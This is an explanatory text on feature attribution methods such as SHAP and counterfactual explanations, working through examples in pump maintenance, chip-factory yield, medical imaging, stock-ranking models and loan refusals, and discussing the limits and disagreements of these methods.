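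TreeSHAP comes in two versions that treat unknown features differently. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes the path-dependent version. At a split on a known feature, this version follows the branch that matches the feature's value. At a split on an unknown feature, it averages the branches, weighting each by the number of training examples that went down it. For example, a tree might first split on vibration. Of the training pumps, 80% vibrated little and got a risk of 0.05. The other 20% went to a second split, where pumps with hot oil got a risk of 0.70. If the oil is hot and the vibration is unknown, the value is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.18.

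The other version, called interventional or background SHAP, fills in the unknown features from a chosen set of reference machines. If that set contains only healthy pumps with little vibration, the value is 0.05 instead of 0.18. Both versions are exact but measure different things, so two programs can show different scores for the same model and pump.

A technician can easily end up with whichever version is most convenient to compute. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that the background version can take a lot of computation. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), the path-dependent version is built into XGBoost, while the standard SHAP package limits the background version to 100 reference examples. Lundberg and Lee started from a definition in which the missing readings depend on the known ones. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025)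 reports that exact calculation under this definition is intractable even for simple decision trees.

### The impossibility theorems

A technician who reads "vibration: +0.40" may want to know whether slightly less vibration would lower the predicted risk. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that people cannot in general answer such questions from the scores of any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

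The main theorem depends on two assumptions. First, at least some of the reference values lie outside the range the question is about. If the technician asks about vibration between 7 and 9 mm per second, a reference of 2 meets this condition. Second, the set of possible models is broad enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. The set of moderately sized neural networks meets this condition.

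In this example with a single feature, all three models assign a risk of 0.40 to a pump with a vibration of 8 and a risk of 0.10 to the reference pump.

| Vibration (mm per second) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (reference) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 8 (actual) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Attribution | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

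Because of completeness, the score is 0.40 − 0.10 in all three models. Yet lowering the vibration from 8 to 7 does nothing in model A, removes most of the risk in model B and raises the risk in model C. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any score can occur with any model behaviour near the actual reading. So a positive score does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. For example, the pump's hours since service could score zero today even though the predicted risk jumps after another 50 hours.

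They state the theorem in terms of a test that uses the scores to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. The test's sensitivity is its guaranteed chance of recognising one behaviour, and its specificity is its guaranteed chance of recognising the other. For any such test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so no test based only on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

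The theorem describes the worst case. Models trained on real data might behave more simply, in which case it would be too pessimistic. For linear models, for instance, the scores show how the output responds. A tree ensemble's output changes in steps rather than along sloping lines, so it does not meet the second assumption as written, but steps can easily reproduce all three columns of the table.

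To find out how much the worst case matters, Bilodeau and colleagues first considered a family of very simple curves, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a chosen at random. At the point they examined, the sign of the score differed from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because both depend only on the model's behaviour near the example, but no method did well on images.

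The theorems leave another way to answer the technician's question, which is to change the reading and run the model again. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the technician wants to detect a change of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials detect it with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

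without false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each trial has a 40% chance of success and five trials reach 92%. The cost rises steeply when many features change together. For ten features and the same values, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

The formula does not apply to trees, because their output jumps. The jumps happen only at the thresholds where the trees split, so running the model once between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, and once below the lowest and once above the highest, covers every possible effect of changing one sensor's reading.

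### Choosing machines in a chip factory

Even when a model's response to a change is known, the factory or pump may respond differently. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, report one of the few cases in which people used attributions to choose changes and then tested them in an experiment. Hitachi ABB makes transistor chips in Lenzburg, Switzerland, in a sequence of 200 processes. The yield of a batch is the share of its chips that pass the final electrical test. To keep the true figures confidential, the company rescaled yields from 0 for the worst batch to 100 for the best, with an average of 82.1.

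The researchers had 3,614 measurements for each of 1,197 batches. They trained boosted trees on 957 batches and tested them on the other 240, where the average error was 6.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the best linear models and 9.1 for always predicting the average yield. TreeSHAP took about one second to explain the whole training set on an office computer. The researchers averaged the absolute Shapley values for each measurement and added up the averages within each process. Process 25, which implants impurities in the silicon, had the highest total, 4.18. Process 166, an etching step, was second with 2.30, and 159 of the 200 processes were below 0.1.

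Nobody could set the measurements in these two processes directly. The factory's engineers suggested that the measurements might depend on which machine did the work, so the researchers averaged the scores for each machine. The averages ran from −13.40 for the worst machine to +2.40 for the best in process 25, and from −13.48 to +1.57 in process 166.

The factory then made a new batch of 24 wafers (the silicon slices it cuts into chips) and divided them into four groups of six. All wafers went through the same machines except in these two processes. The table gives the rescaled yields.

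| | Process 25 on worst machine | Process 25 on best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Process 166 on worst machine | 38.2 | 50.6 |
| Process 166 on best machine | 85.7 | 86.0 |

Both changes helped, but the attributions predicted the size of each gain poorly. Based on the differences between average scores, changing machines should have added about 16 points in process 25 and 15 in process 166. In the experiment, the change in process 25 added 12.4 or 0.3 points, depending on the machine used in the other process, and the change in process 166 added 47.5 or 35.4. Averaged over the two possible orders of making the changes, as in a Shapley value, the gains were about 6 points for process 25 and 41 for process 166. These figures are rough because each group had only six wafers, but the process that SHAP had ranked first clearly gave the smaller gain.

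Senoner and colleagues attribute this to how often the factory had used each machine. The importance scores are averages over past batches, and more of those batches had gone through the bad machines in process 25 than through the bad ones in process 166. The ranking therefore reflects how much each process had contributed to past variation in yield, which is not what a manager who can afford only one change needs to know.

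Once the experiment had confirmed the differences, the company's experts looked for physical causes. The two bad machines in process 25 were prone to particles that ruin chips. In process 166, the loading mechanism of one type of machine scratched the wafers at four positions. A physical cause justifies a permanent change much better than an attribution does, but the engineers had used the attributions to decide where to look among 200 processes.

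The gain from 38.2 to 86.0 is the difference between the worst route and the best, but the factory did not normally send every batch through the worst machines. Compared with the average past yield, the best route reduced yield loss by 21.7%. The company later used the method on another chip and reported that yield loss fell by 51.3%. That figure comes from comparing production before and after the change, without a control group, so other changes at the factory may have contributed to the drop.

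Simpler methods did less well on the same data. A linear model restricted to the most useful measurements included one from process 25 and none from process 166. A single decision tree did not flag the worst-performing machine in process 166. The company said its usual tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had not detected the two processes behind the later improvement. However, no group of engineers chose changes without SHAP, so the experiment shows that these machines mattered but not that SHAP generally leads engineers to better choices.

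Senoner and colleagues also point out that the method can find only causes that varied in the past. If an oven has always run at the same wrong temperature, the training data include no parts made at the right one, and temperature will get no attribution even if it ruins many parts.

### Heatmaps for inspectors and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, did include a group without explanations. At a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, 48 workers each judged 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. A random draw decided which workers also got a heatmap of the suspected defect. In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists judged 50 chest X-rays,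 seven of which showed a lung lesion, again with or without heatmaps.

The table gives averages in per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty and faultless cases.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
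| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

The heatmaps clearly helped the factory workers without slowing them down, as both groups spent about five seconds on each picture. But the AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so workers without heatmaps would have done better by accepting all its predictions, and those with heatmaps were on average only slightly better than the AI. Most of the gain came from workers overruling fewer correct predictions and missing fewer defects that the AI had caught.

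There is little evidence on wrong predictions, because the AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Workers with heatmaps corrected an average of 4.8 of the five errors, compared with 4.3 for those without. Radiologists with heatmaps corrected about 2.5, compared with 2.9 for those without. The radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and did better overall because it was usually right.

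One likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers could check the explanations more easily than the radiologists could. The factory heatmaps, which were not Shapley values, marked where a board differed from a faultless one, and a worker could look at the marked spot to see whether a component was missing. A radiologist shown a bright area on an X-ray still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion. Senoner and colleagues expected experts to benefit because experts can compare an explanation with what they know. But when the researchers repeated the factory task with people recruited online, balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7 for experienced workers. This suggests that the heatmaps helped mainly by showing people where to look.

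A maintenance technician is usually in the same position as the radiologist. A score for vibration does not identify a visible crack, and checking the bearing for wear may require taking the pump apart.

### Studies with maintenance technicians

Most papers on explained fault diagnosis report a model's accuracy and display its attributions, but appear not to test users. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis*, found that SHAP and related importance scores are the most widely used explanations in the field. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) calls technicians' distrust of black-box models legitimate caution and presents SHAP and a version of Grad-CAM for sensor signals as the response. Finding out whether such scores lead technicians to trust the right predictions requires studying technicians as well as computing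 the scores.

*An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, 2026) used XGBoost to sort Scania trucks into five classes, numbered 0 to 4. The model had the lowest cost of the four approaches compared, but of the 3,052 test trucks it put in class 4, only 51 belonged there and 2,928 belonged in class 0. The paper provides a chart of global feature importance to help engineers and fleet managers understand each maintenance suggestion. The chart is the same for every truck, so a mechanic could not use it to pick out the 51 that belonged in class 4.

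Two studies did involve users. Robatto Simard (2024) tested a maintenance program called VulcanH with nine maintenance experts from five mines in eastern Canada. They were willing to rely on its failure predictions if it explained them suitably, and they preferred graphs that covered the full range of the data. This is evidence of what experts want and intend to do, but not of whether they would have repaired the right part. Cummins (2026), in *The impacts of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on predictive maintenance Tasks*, came closer to real work by having participants fix simulated faults using a maintenance system that included explanations. Participants rated their confidence and satisfaction after each repair, but they could give high ratings even after replacing a bearing that wasn't faulty.

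A stronger study would randomly assign technicians to see the model's predictions with or without attributions as they diagnose real or simulated faults, including some that the model gets wrong. It would count wrong replacements and missed faults, as the Siemens experiment counted misjudged boards.

### Checks before and after a repair

A technician can check the sensor first, because a high score for vibration depends on an accurate reading. A handheld instrument on the pump housing will reveal a loose bracket or a faulty cable in minutes. If the handheld reading is normal, the technician can enter it in the model in place of the sensor's value, and the predicted risk will drop to 0.20 without any repair.

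If the reading is right, it should fit a known fault. Damage to the outer ring of a bearing produces a knock each time a ball rolls over it, which is typically about 80 knocks a second with eight balls and a shaft that turns 25 times a second. A badly balanced rotor shakes the pump once per turn, or 25 times a second, and a new bearing will not fix it. An attribution for overall vibration cannot distinguish these faults. The version of Grad-CAM for sensor signals can highlight the frequencies that influenced a network most, and the technician can compare them with those expected for each fault.

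The scores don't show whether the output would fall to 0.20 or stay high after the repair. To find out, the technician can run the model again with vibration set to the level expected after the repair and the other readings unchanged. If a new bearing would also cool the oil, the technician should change both readings. Several values between the current and expected levels are also worth trying, since a model like C in the earlier table would predict a higher risk after a small improvement.

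The last check comes after the repair and can't rely on the model's own estimate, which would have fallen even if the technician had only tightened the bracket. The old bearing is the best evidence. If it is pitted, the diagnosis was probably right, and if it is smooth, the fault may still be in the pump. The technician should also measure vibration and temperature again under the same load, ideally before making a second repair. Replacing the bearing and the cooler together may fix the pump, but the technician won't know which repair mattered. The chip factory could tell which of its changes mattered only because it had tested each one both alone and combined.

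## Explaining a model that ranks investments

A portfolio manager who buys a stock because a model ranked it highly has nothing to inspect, unlike a technician who can take out an old bearing and see whether it is worn. The stock's price may rise even if the model's reasons were bad. She may still need an explanation before she can trade. In *Explainable AI Methods in Finance*, a set of conference slides, Bianchi (2025) describes risk committees that reject models with good results on past data because nobody can explain a £100 million position. According to the trade article *The AI explainability barrier is lowering*, open-source software can now produce explanations almost off the shelf.

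### Noisy returns and convenient stories

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, compared 13 models that predict the monthly returns of US stocks. Their data covered nearly 30,000 stocks from 1957 to 2016. They scored each model by

R² = 1 − Σ (actual return − predicted return)² / Σ (actual return)²,

where returns are measured above the interest on Treasury bills. A model that predicts zero for every stock scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. The best model, a neural network with three hidden layers, scored 0.40%. A linear regression on three well-known features scored 0.16%, and one that used all 920 features scored −3.46%, which is worse than always predicting zero.

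An R² of 0.40% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between forecasts and returns. Suppose a stock's monthly return typically varies by 10 percentage points and the model correctly puts its expected return 0.6 points above the average. The stock will then beat the average in only about 52 months out of 100. The manager would need well over 1,500 independent picks to distinguish this success rate from coin flipping.

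Such small advantages are still valuable across thousands of stocks. Gu and colleagues built a portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest. Its Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) was 1.35 with the neural network's forecasts and 0.61 with the three-feature regression's. But the result of any single trade is almost no evidence of whether the forecast behind it was well founded.

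The manager can't rely on economic sense either, because she can find a plausible explanation for most rankings. A stock may rank highly after a bad month because investors overreacted to bad news, or after a good year because they were slow to react to good news. Both patterns were among the strongest in the study. If a programming error reversed the sign of a signal, she could probably explain the reversed version too. As a precaution, she can write down the expected direction of each signal before looking at the attributions.

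The relations between a model's inputs and investment returns also change. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Li, Turkington and Yazdani (2020) report that buying currencies that had risen over the past year earned 0.91% a year from 1990 to 2015 but lost 1.82% a year from 2016 to March 2019. An attribution computed in 2015 could have faithfully described how a model used this trend without giving any sign that the strategy would start losing money.

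### Which signals the stock models used

Gu and colleagues started with 94 characteristics of each stock, such as its size and recent returns. They included each characteristic on its own and multiplied by each of eight economic indicators, then added 74 industry codes, for a total of 920 features. Every month they ranked the stocks on each characteristic and rescaled the ranks to run from −1 to 1, so that 0 is the median stock.

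To measure a characteristic's importance, they set it to 0 for every stock, kept the rest of the model unchanged and recorded how far R² fell. Zero is the median stock's value, so the median stock serves as the reference. A second measure summed the squared slopes of the model's output with respect to each characteristic. Tree models have no usable slopes, so for those they used the reduction in error at each split. Within each model, the correlation between the two measures was between 0.84 and 0.98.

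Price trends, including the past month's and past year's returns, ranked highest overall. Liquidity, meaning how easily investors can trade the stock, came next, followed by risk measures such as volatility. Valuation ratios and company fundamentals formed the fourth group. The researchers also added five random features with no relation to future returns, and these ranked near the bottom. A manager can repeat this test with little effort and ignore any signal that ranks no higher than the random ones.

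Both measures used the training data, so they show what the models relied on to fit past data. The ranking also depends on the forecast horizon. When the researchers predicted annual returns, price trends mattered less relative to liquidity and risk.

The models agreed much less about the economic indicators. The table covers three of the eight indicators and gives each one's share of the total importance of all eight. The default spread is the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds, and the term spread is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

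| Model | Monthly R² | Book-to-market ratio of the whole market | Default spread | Term spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (linear) | 0.11% | 34.0% | 42.1% | 0.3% |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 10.9% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 12.5% | 22.9% | 15.3% |
| Neural network, three layers | 0.40% | 27.9% | 0.1% | 10.9% |

The neural network was not significantly more accurate than the tree models. Yet a manager using the random forest would conclude that credit conditions matter a great deal, and one using the neural network that they hardly matter. Both could be right about their own model, but Gu and colleagues warn that better predictions do not by themselves identify the economic mechanisms behind returns.

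### Two signals with the same information

Return predictors are often closely related, which makes it unclear how to divide credit between them. Suppose the manager buys the same momentum figure from two data suppliers, as x₁ and x₂. Both average 0 across stocks, and both equal 1 for the stock she is considering. The model is f = 2 × x₁, so it doesn't use x₂, and its output for this stock is 2.

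Interventional Shapley values fill in an unknown feature independently of the known one, whereas conditional Shapley values, which Lundberg and Lee started from, fill it in with the value that the known feature implies.

| Known features | Output, inputs changed independently | Output, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
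| Shapley value of x₁ | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, knowing x₂ is enough to work out x₁, so whichever feature comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1.

The interventional values show which inputs the model's formula uses. If the second supplier's data arrive corrupted, the output will not change, as the score of 0 correctly implies. People who prefer this version argue that an explanation of a model should never credit a feature the model ignores.

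The conditional values instead measure how much learning each figure would change one's expectation of the output. Their defenders argue that x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0 never occurs, so the model's output there is irrelevant. For example, 12 × x₁ − 10 × x₂ gives the same forecast as 2 × x₁ for every real stock. The interventional values for this new formula are 12 and −10, so high momentum at the second supplier appears to count against a stock, but the conditional values are still 1 and 1. The conditional values would also stay the same if retraining switched the model from x₁ to x₂, whereas the interventional values would change from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2.

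Most signals are only partly correlated. If x₁ and x₂ have the same variance and the expected value of each, given the other, is ρ times the other, the conditional values become 2 − ρ and ρ. When the correlation ρ is 0.5, they are 1.5 and 0.5, while the interventional values remain 2 and 0.

A manager who wants to audit the data feeds needs the interventional version. If she wants to know what kind of bet the position represents, she can add up the scores for all momentum signals. In this example the total is 2 under either version. With more features, the two totals can differ if momentum is also correlated with signals outside the group.

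Redundancy also affects global importance. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and their sum predicts a quantity perfectly. Setting either one to zero halves the prediction and lowers R² from 100% to 75%, so each seems to account for a quarter of the accuracy, but setting both to zero removes all of it. A group of similar price signals may therefore matter more than their separate scores indicate.

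### Splitting a currency forecast into its parts

A score also leaves out how the model uses a feature. Li and colleagues separated linear effects, nonlinear effects and interactions in models that predict currency returns a month ahead. The models used five features: the interest-rate gap between two countries, a measure of fair value, the past year's exchange-rate trend, the gap in stock-market returns, and turbulence (how unusual recent currency movements were).

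Their method begins with partial dependence. The software fixes one feature at a chosen value, combines it with every set of values that the other features took in the data, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other values gives a curve. The researchers fit a straight line to the curve and measure

- the linear effect, as the average distance of the line from its own mean
- the nonlinear effect, as the average distance of the curve from the line
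- the interaction of two features, as the average size of what remains when both vary together and one subtracts their separate curves.

Suppose a model predicts a monthly return of 0.3% × gap in calm markets and −0.1% × gap in turbulent ones. The gap is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, and half the months are turbulent. For a given gap, the prediction averages 0.1% × gap across the two kinds of month, so the linear effect is 0.1% and the nonlinear effect is zero. The prediction differs from this average by 0.2% × gap in calm months and −0.2% × gap in turbulent ones, so the interaction is 0.2%, twice the linear effect. A manager who knew only the average effect would get the sign of the model's prediction wrong in every turbulent month.

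All three machine-learning models in the study showed this kind of pattern. In calm markets they favoured currencies with higher interest rates, a well-known strategy called the carry trade, and in highly turbulent markets they did the opposite, which is consistent with earlier research. The relative linear effects of the features were also nearly the same across the three models.

The researchers trained the models on data up to 2015 and tested them on the next 39 months. The table gives each portfolio's annual return divided by its risk.

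| Model | Training, 1990–2015 | Test, 2016–March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | 1.08 | 0.95 |

Gradient boosting and the neural network had a large advantage in training, but it almost vanished in the test. Li and colleagues suggest mild overfitting as one reason. The carry-trade reversal had seemed well supported because three different models had learned it and it made economic sense, but models that included it did hardly better than a linear model that could not represent it. The reversal may still be real, since the margin of error on each ratio over 39 months is roughly 1.1 in either direction, and a turbulence effect may have little influence in a calm period.

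### When explanation methods disagree

A manager who doubts one attribution may compute another with a different method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all said that scores were not comparable across methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

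The researchers turned these habits into measures. Suppose two methods list these top four features for one stock:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Momentum (+) | Momentum (+) |
| 2 | Size (−) | Size (+) |
| 3 | Volatility (−) | Turnover (+) |
| 4 | Turnover (+) | Valuation (+) |

Three of the four features appear on both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Momentum and size have the same rank on both, so rank agreement is 0.5. Momentum and turnover have the same sign, so sign agreement is 0.5. Only momentum matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. Two other measures compare how the methods order any features the user selects. One calculates a rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs of features that both methods put in the same order.

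Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on models of tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on a table with seven features describing criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions. The methods agreed somewhat more on the top five features, but any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. They generally disagreed more on a second table, which had 20 features. For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP when they scored large patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image when they scored pixels.

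The researchers then showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations. When a disagreement involved Kernel SHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. Participants often chose a method because it had better theory, was more recent, gave an explanation that matched their intuition, or was the usual choice for tabular data. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

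A manager who chooses the explanation that matches her intuition is selecting for plausibility, and will tend to keep the attribution that supports what she already believes. It is better to first check whether the methods measure the same thing, because the values 2 and 0 differ from 1 and 1, yet both pairs are correct.

Methods can also agree because they share a flaw, so agreement does not prove that their explanations are faithful. LIME and Kernel SHAP both run the model on altered inputs, so combinations of signals that never occur can mislead both in the same way. In the tests on tabular data, integrated gradients consistently agreed with a simpler method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Integrated gradients makes a similar calculation using the value's distance from a reference, so the two would tend to agree even where such products are a poor guide to the model's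 reasoning.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that lets developers adjust the amount of disagreement. This might give a manager more consistent reports, but agreement produced by training is weak evidence that the signals will predict returns.

### Models that read company reports

Investment firms increasingly use language models alongside tables of signals. Practitioner briefs from CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, describe firms piloting assistants that combine company filings, internal research and market data. If such a system also ranks stocks, an attribution method can score each word in a report for its influence on the ranking. In the tests by Krishna and colleagues, attribution methods disagreed severely on text. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs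 of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. That classifier was a small network of an older type, so the figure may not hold for current language models.

Past data can also be a misleading test of a language model because the model's training text may include later news. If the manager tests one on company reports from 2019, it could rank the companies accurately by recalling how they fared. An attribution might highlight "strong demand" in a report even though the ranking depended on the company's name. She can replace names and dates and see whether the ranking changes, but other details may still identify the company. A safer test uses only reports published after the model's training text ends.

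### What investors and supervisors ask for

According to CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), portfolio managers and traders want quick, visual accounts of what drives a position, while risk teams want scenario analysis and stress tests. The report notes that there are no standard benchmarks for the quality of explanations, and warns that users often trust outputs without examining them, which leads to confirmation bias. It also discusses evaluative AI, an alternative in which the system presents evidence for and against competing hypotheses instead of recommending a decision. For a stock, the manager would see the case for selling next to the case for buying.

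Supervisors focus on banks and insurers, especially on models that determine how much capital these firms must hold. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reviews guidelines from five countries. Only a couple mention explainability by name, but many require it in effect, for instance by expecting senior managers to understand a model well enough to challenge it. The paper describes existing explanation methods as sometimes inaccurate, unstable or misleading. It suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the firm manages the risks, perhaps with limits on where the firm uses it or how low its capital estimates can go.

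The same paper summarises guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which says insurers could require tools such as Shapley values or LIME for complex systems, while recognising their limits. They could also use complex models only to challenge and refine traditional ones. A portfolio manager could do the same by running a simple model alongside the complex one and investigating the stocks they rank most differently.

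None of this shows that explanations lead to better investments. Suppose an advice program makes 100 recommendations, 55 of them good, and explanations raise the share that clients follow from 60% to 80%, equally for good and bad advice. Clients then follow 44 good recommendations and 36 bad ones, up from 33 and 27. They follow a third more recommendations, but the share of those that are good is still 55%. An experiment on explained advice should include recommendations from a flawed model and measure whether explanations lead people to reject more of them. A simulated market would help, because the researchers would know which choice had the better odds and would not have to judge it by its return, which depends partly on luck.

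### Tests before trading

The manager first needs to test the model on a period later than its training data. Gu and colleagues used 1957–1974 for the first training set, the next 12 years to tune the models, and 1987–2016 for testing. They refitted the models every year but always tested them on later returns. They also assumed a delay of at least four months for quarterly company data and at least six for annual data. Without these delays, a model could use earnings that investors had not yet seen. An attribution would rank earnings highly with or without the delays, as with creatinine at the two hospitals.

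Trading costs can reverse a choice between two sound models. Suppose one model relies on last month's returns and its picks gain an extra 0.5% a month. The signal changes quickly, so the manager must replace 80% of the portfolio every month. If selling one stock and buying another costs 0.5% of the amount moved, trading costs 0.4% of the portfolio and reduces the extra gain to 0.1%. A slower model's picks gain only an extra 0.3%, but the manager replaces just 10% of the portfolio each month, which costs 0.05% and leaves 0.25%. The attributions would show that the first model relies on a fast-changing signal, but the manager has to calculate the trading cost separately.

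Trading costs also depend on which stocks the model picks. In Gu and colleagues' study, the neural network portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 2.45 when all stocks were weighted equally and 1.35 when larger companies had more weight. Small companies' shares usually cost more to trade, so an investor may not achieve the full 2.45. In *Investable and Interpretable Machine Learning for Equities*, Li, Simon and Turkington (2022) set out to make a model's stock picks investable and interpretable, and "therefore, believable", but a pick that a manager believes in can still lose money after costs.

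She should also retrain the model and compare the attributions. Gu and colleagues found that the ranking of the most important characteristics changed little over 30 yearly refits. Some of this stability came from overlapping data, because each training set was the previous one plus another year. Training on separate periods would be a harder test, and so would changing a neural network's random starting weights. The researchers averaged the forecasts of several networks with different starting weights, so attributions for one network would not describe the averaged forecast that an investor would trade on.

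If the attributions change after retraining, the manager should check whether the forecasts changed too. If the model only switches between two suppliers of the same momentum figure, the interventional scores change, but the forecasts and the total attributed to momentum do not. If attribution shifts from momentum to valuation and the stock ranking changes with it, the model has probably not found a reliable pattern, and she has good reason to keep the position small or not to trade.

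## Explaining a refused loan

Loan applicants do not choose the lender's model, whereas a portfolio manager can decide not to trade on a model they distrust. Many applicants learn about the model only from the reasons in a refusal letter. They may use those reasons to correct a mistake in their records, dispute the decision or improve their chances next time.

Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 × income − 5 × missed payments,

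with income in tens of thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has missed one payment scores 8 − 5 = 3, so the lender refuses her.

### The main reason depends on the comparison

As with the surgical patient's creatinine, how much each feature counted against her depends on the reference applicant she is compared with. The table uses three reference applicants, none of whom has missed a payment.

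| Reference applicant | Reference score | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 6 | 12 | −4 | −5 |
| Income 8 | 16 | −8 | −5 |
| Income 3 | 6 | +2 | −5 |

The main reason is the missed payment in the first row and her income in the second. In the third, which compares her with someone who only just passed, her income counts in her favour.

US lenders have some freedom in choosing the reference. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study with the nonprofit FinRegLab, explains that regulatory guidance lets lenders compare a refused applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants. Lenders may also use other methods that give substantially similar results. Two lenders with the same formula could therefore give this woman different main reasons. A letter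 can list both features when a model has only two, but when a model has hundreds and the letter has room for four reasons, the choice of reference can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation needs no reference applicant. If the woman had earned $50,000, she would have scored 5, and if she had not missed a payment, she would have scored 8. Either change would have been enough for approval, which the contributions do not show. Someone who reads the −4 for income might think she needs to earn $60,000, like the first reference applicant.

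Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions, to help them understand a decision, contest it and see what to change. A lender can give these explanations without disclosing how its model works, which it may want to keep secret and few applicants could follow.

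Training a model usually means adjusting its weights while the data stay fixed. To find a counterfactual, the software keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data instead. It looks for the altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the real applicant, f is the model's output, y′ is the output she wants and d is the distance between the real and altered data. The number λ sets how much a missed target counts against a large change. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

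Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance as

d = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median absolute difference between each person's value of feature k in the data and the median value of that feature. Dividing by it makes features with different units comparable. This distance also tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which are easier to explain.

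Suppose the MAD is 2 for income and 1 for missed payments. With missed payments held at one, the best income approaches 5 as λ increases: it is 4.375 when λ is 0.1, 4.94 when λ is 1 and 4.99 when λ is 10. But if the software can change both features, it will reduce missed payments from 1 to 0.6 instead, because that also gives a score of 5 and has a distance of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for raising income to 5.

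An applicant cannot miss 0.6 of a payment. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed race at each permitted value in turn and kept the closer of the two answers. The same method gives the loan applicant a choice between an income of 5 with one missed payment (distance 0.5) and her present income with none (distance 1). The lender must also count any score above 5 as a success. Otherwise the search will look for a score of exactly 5 and, with no missed payment, propose that she earn only $25,000.

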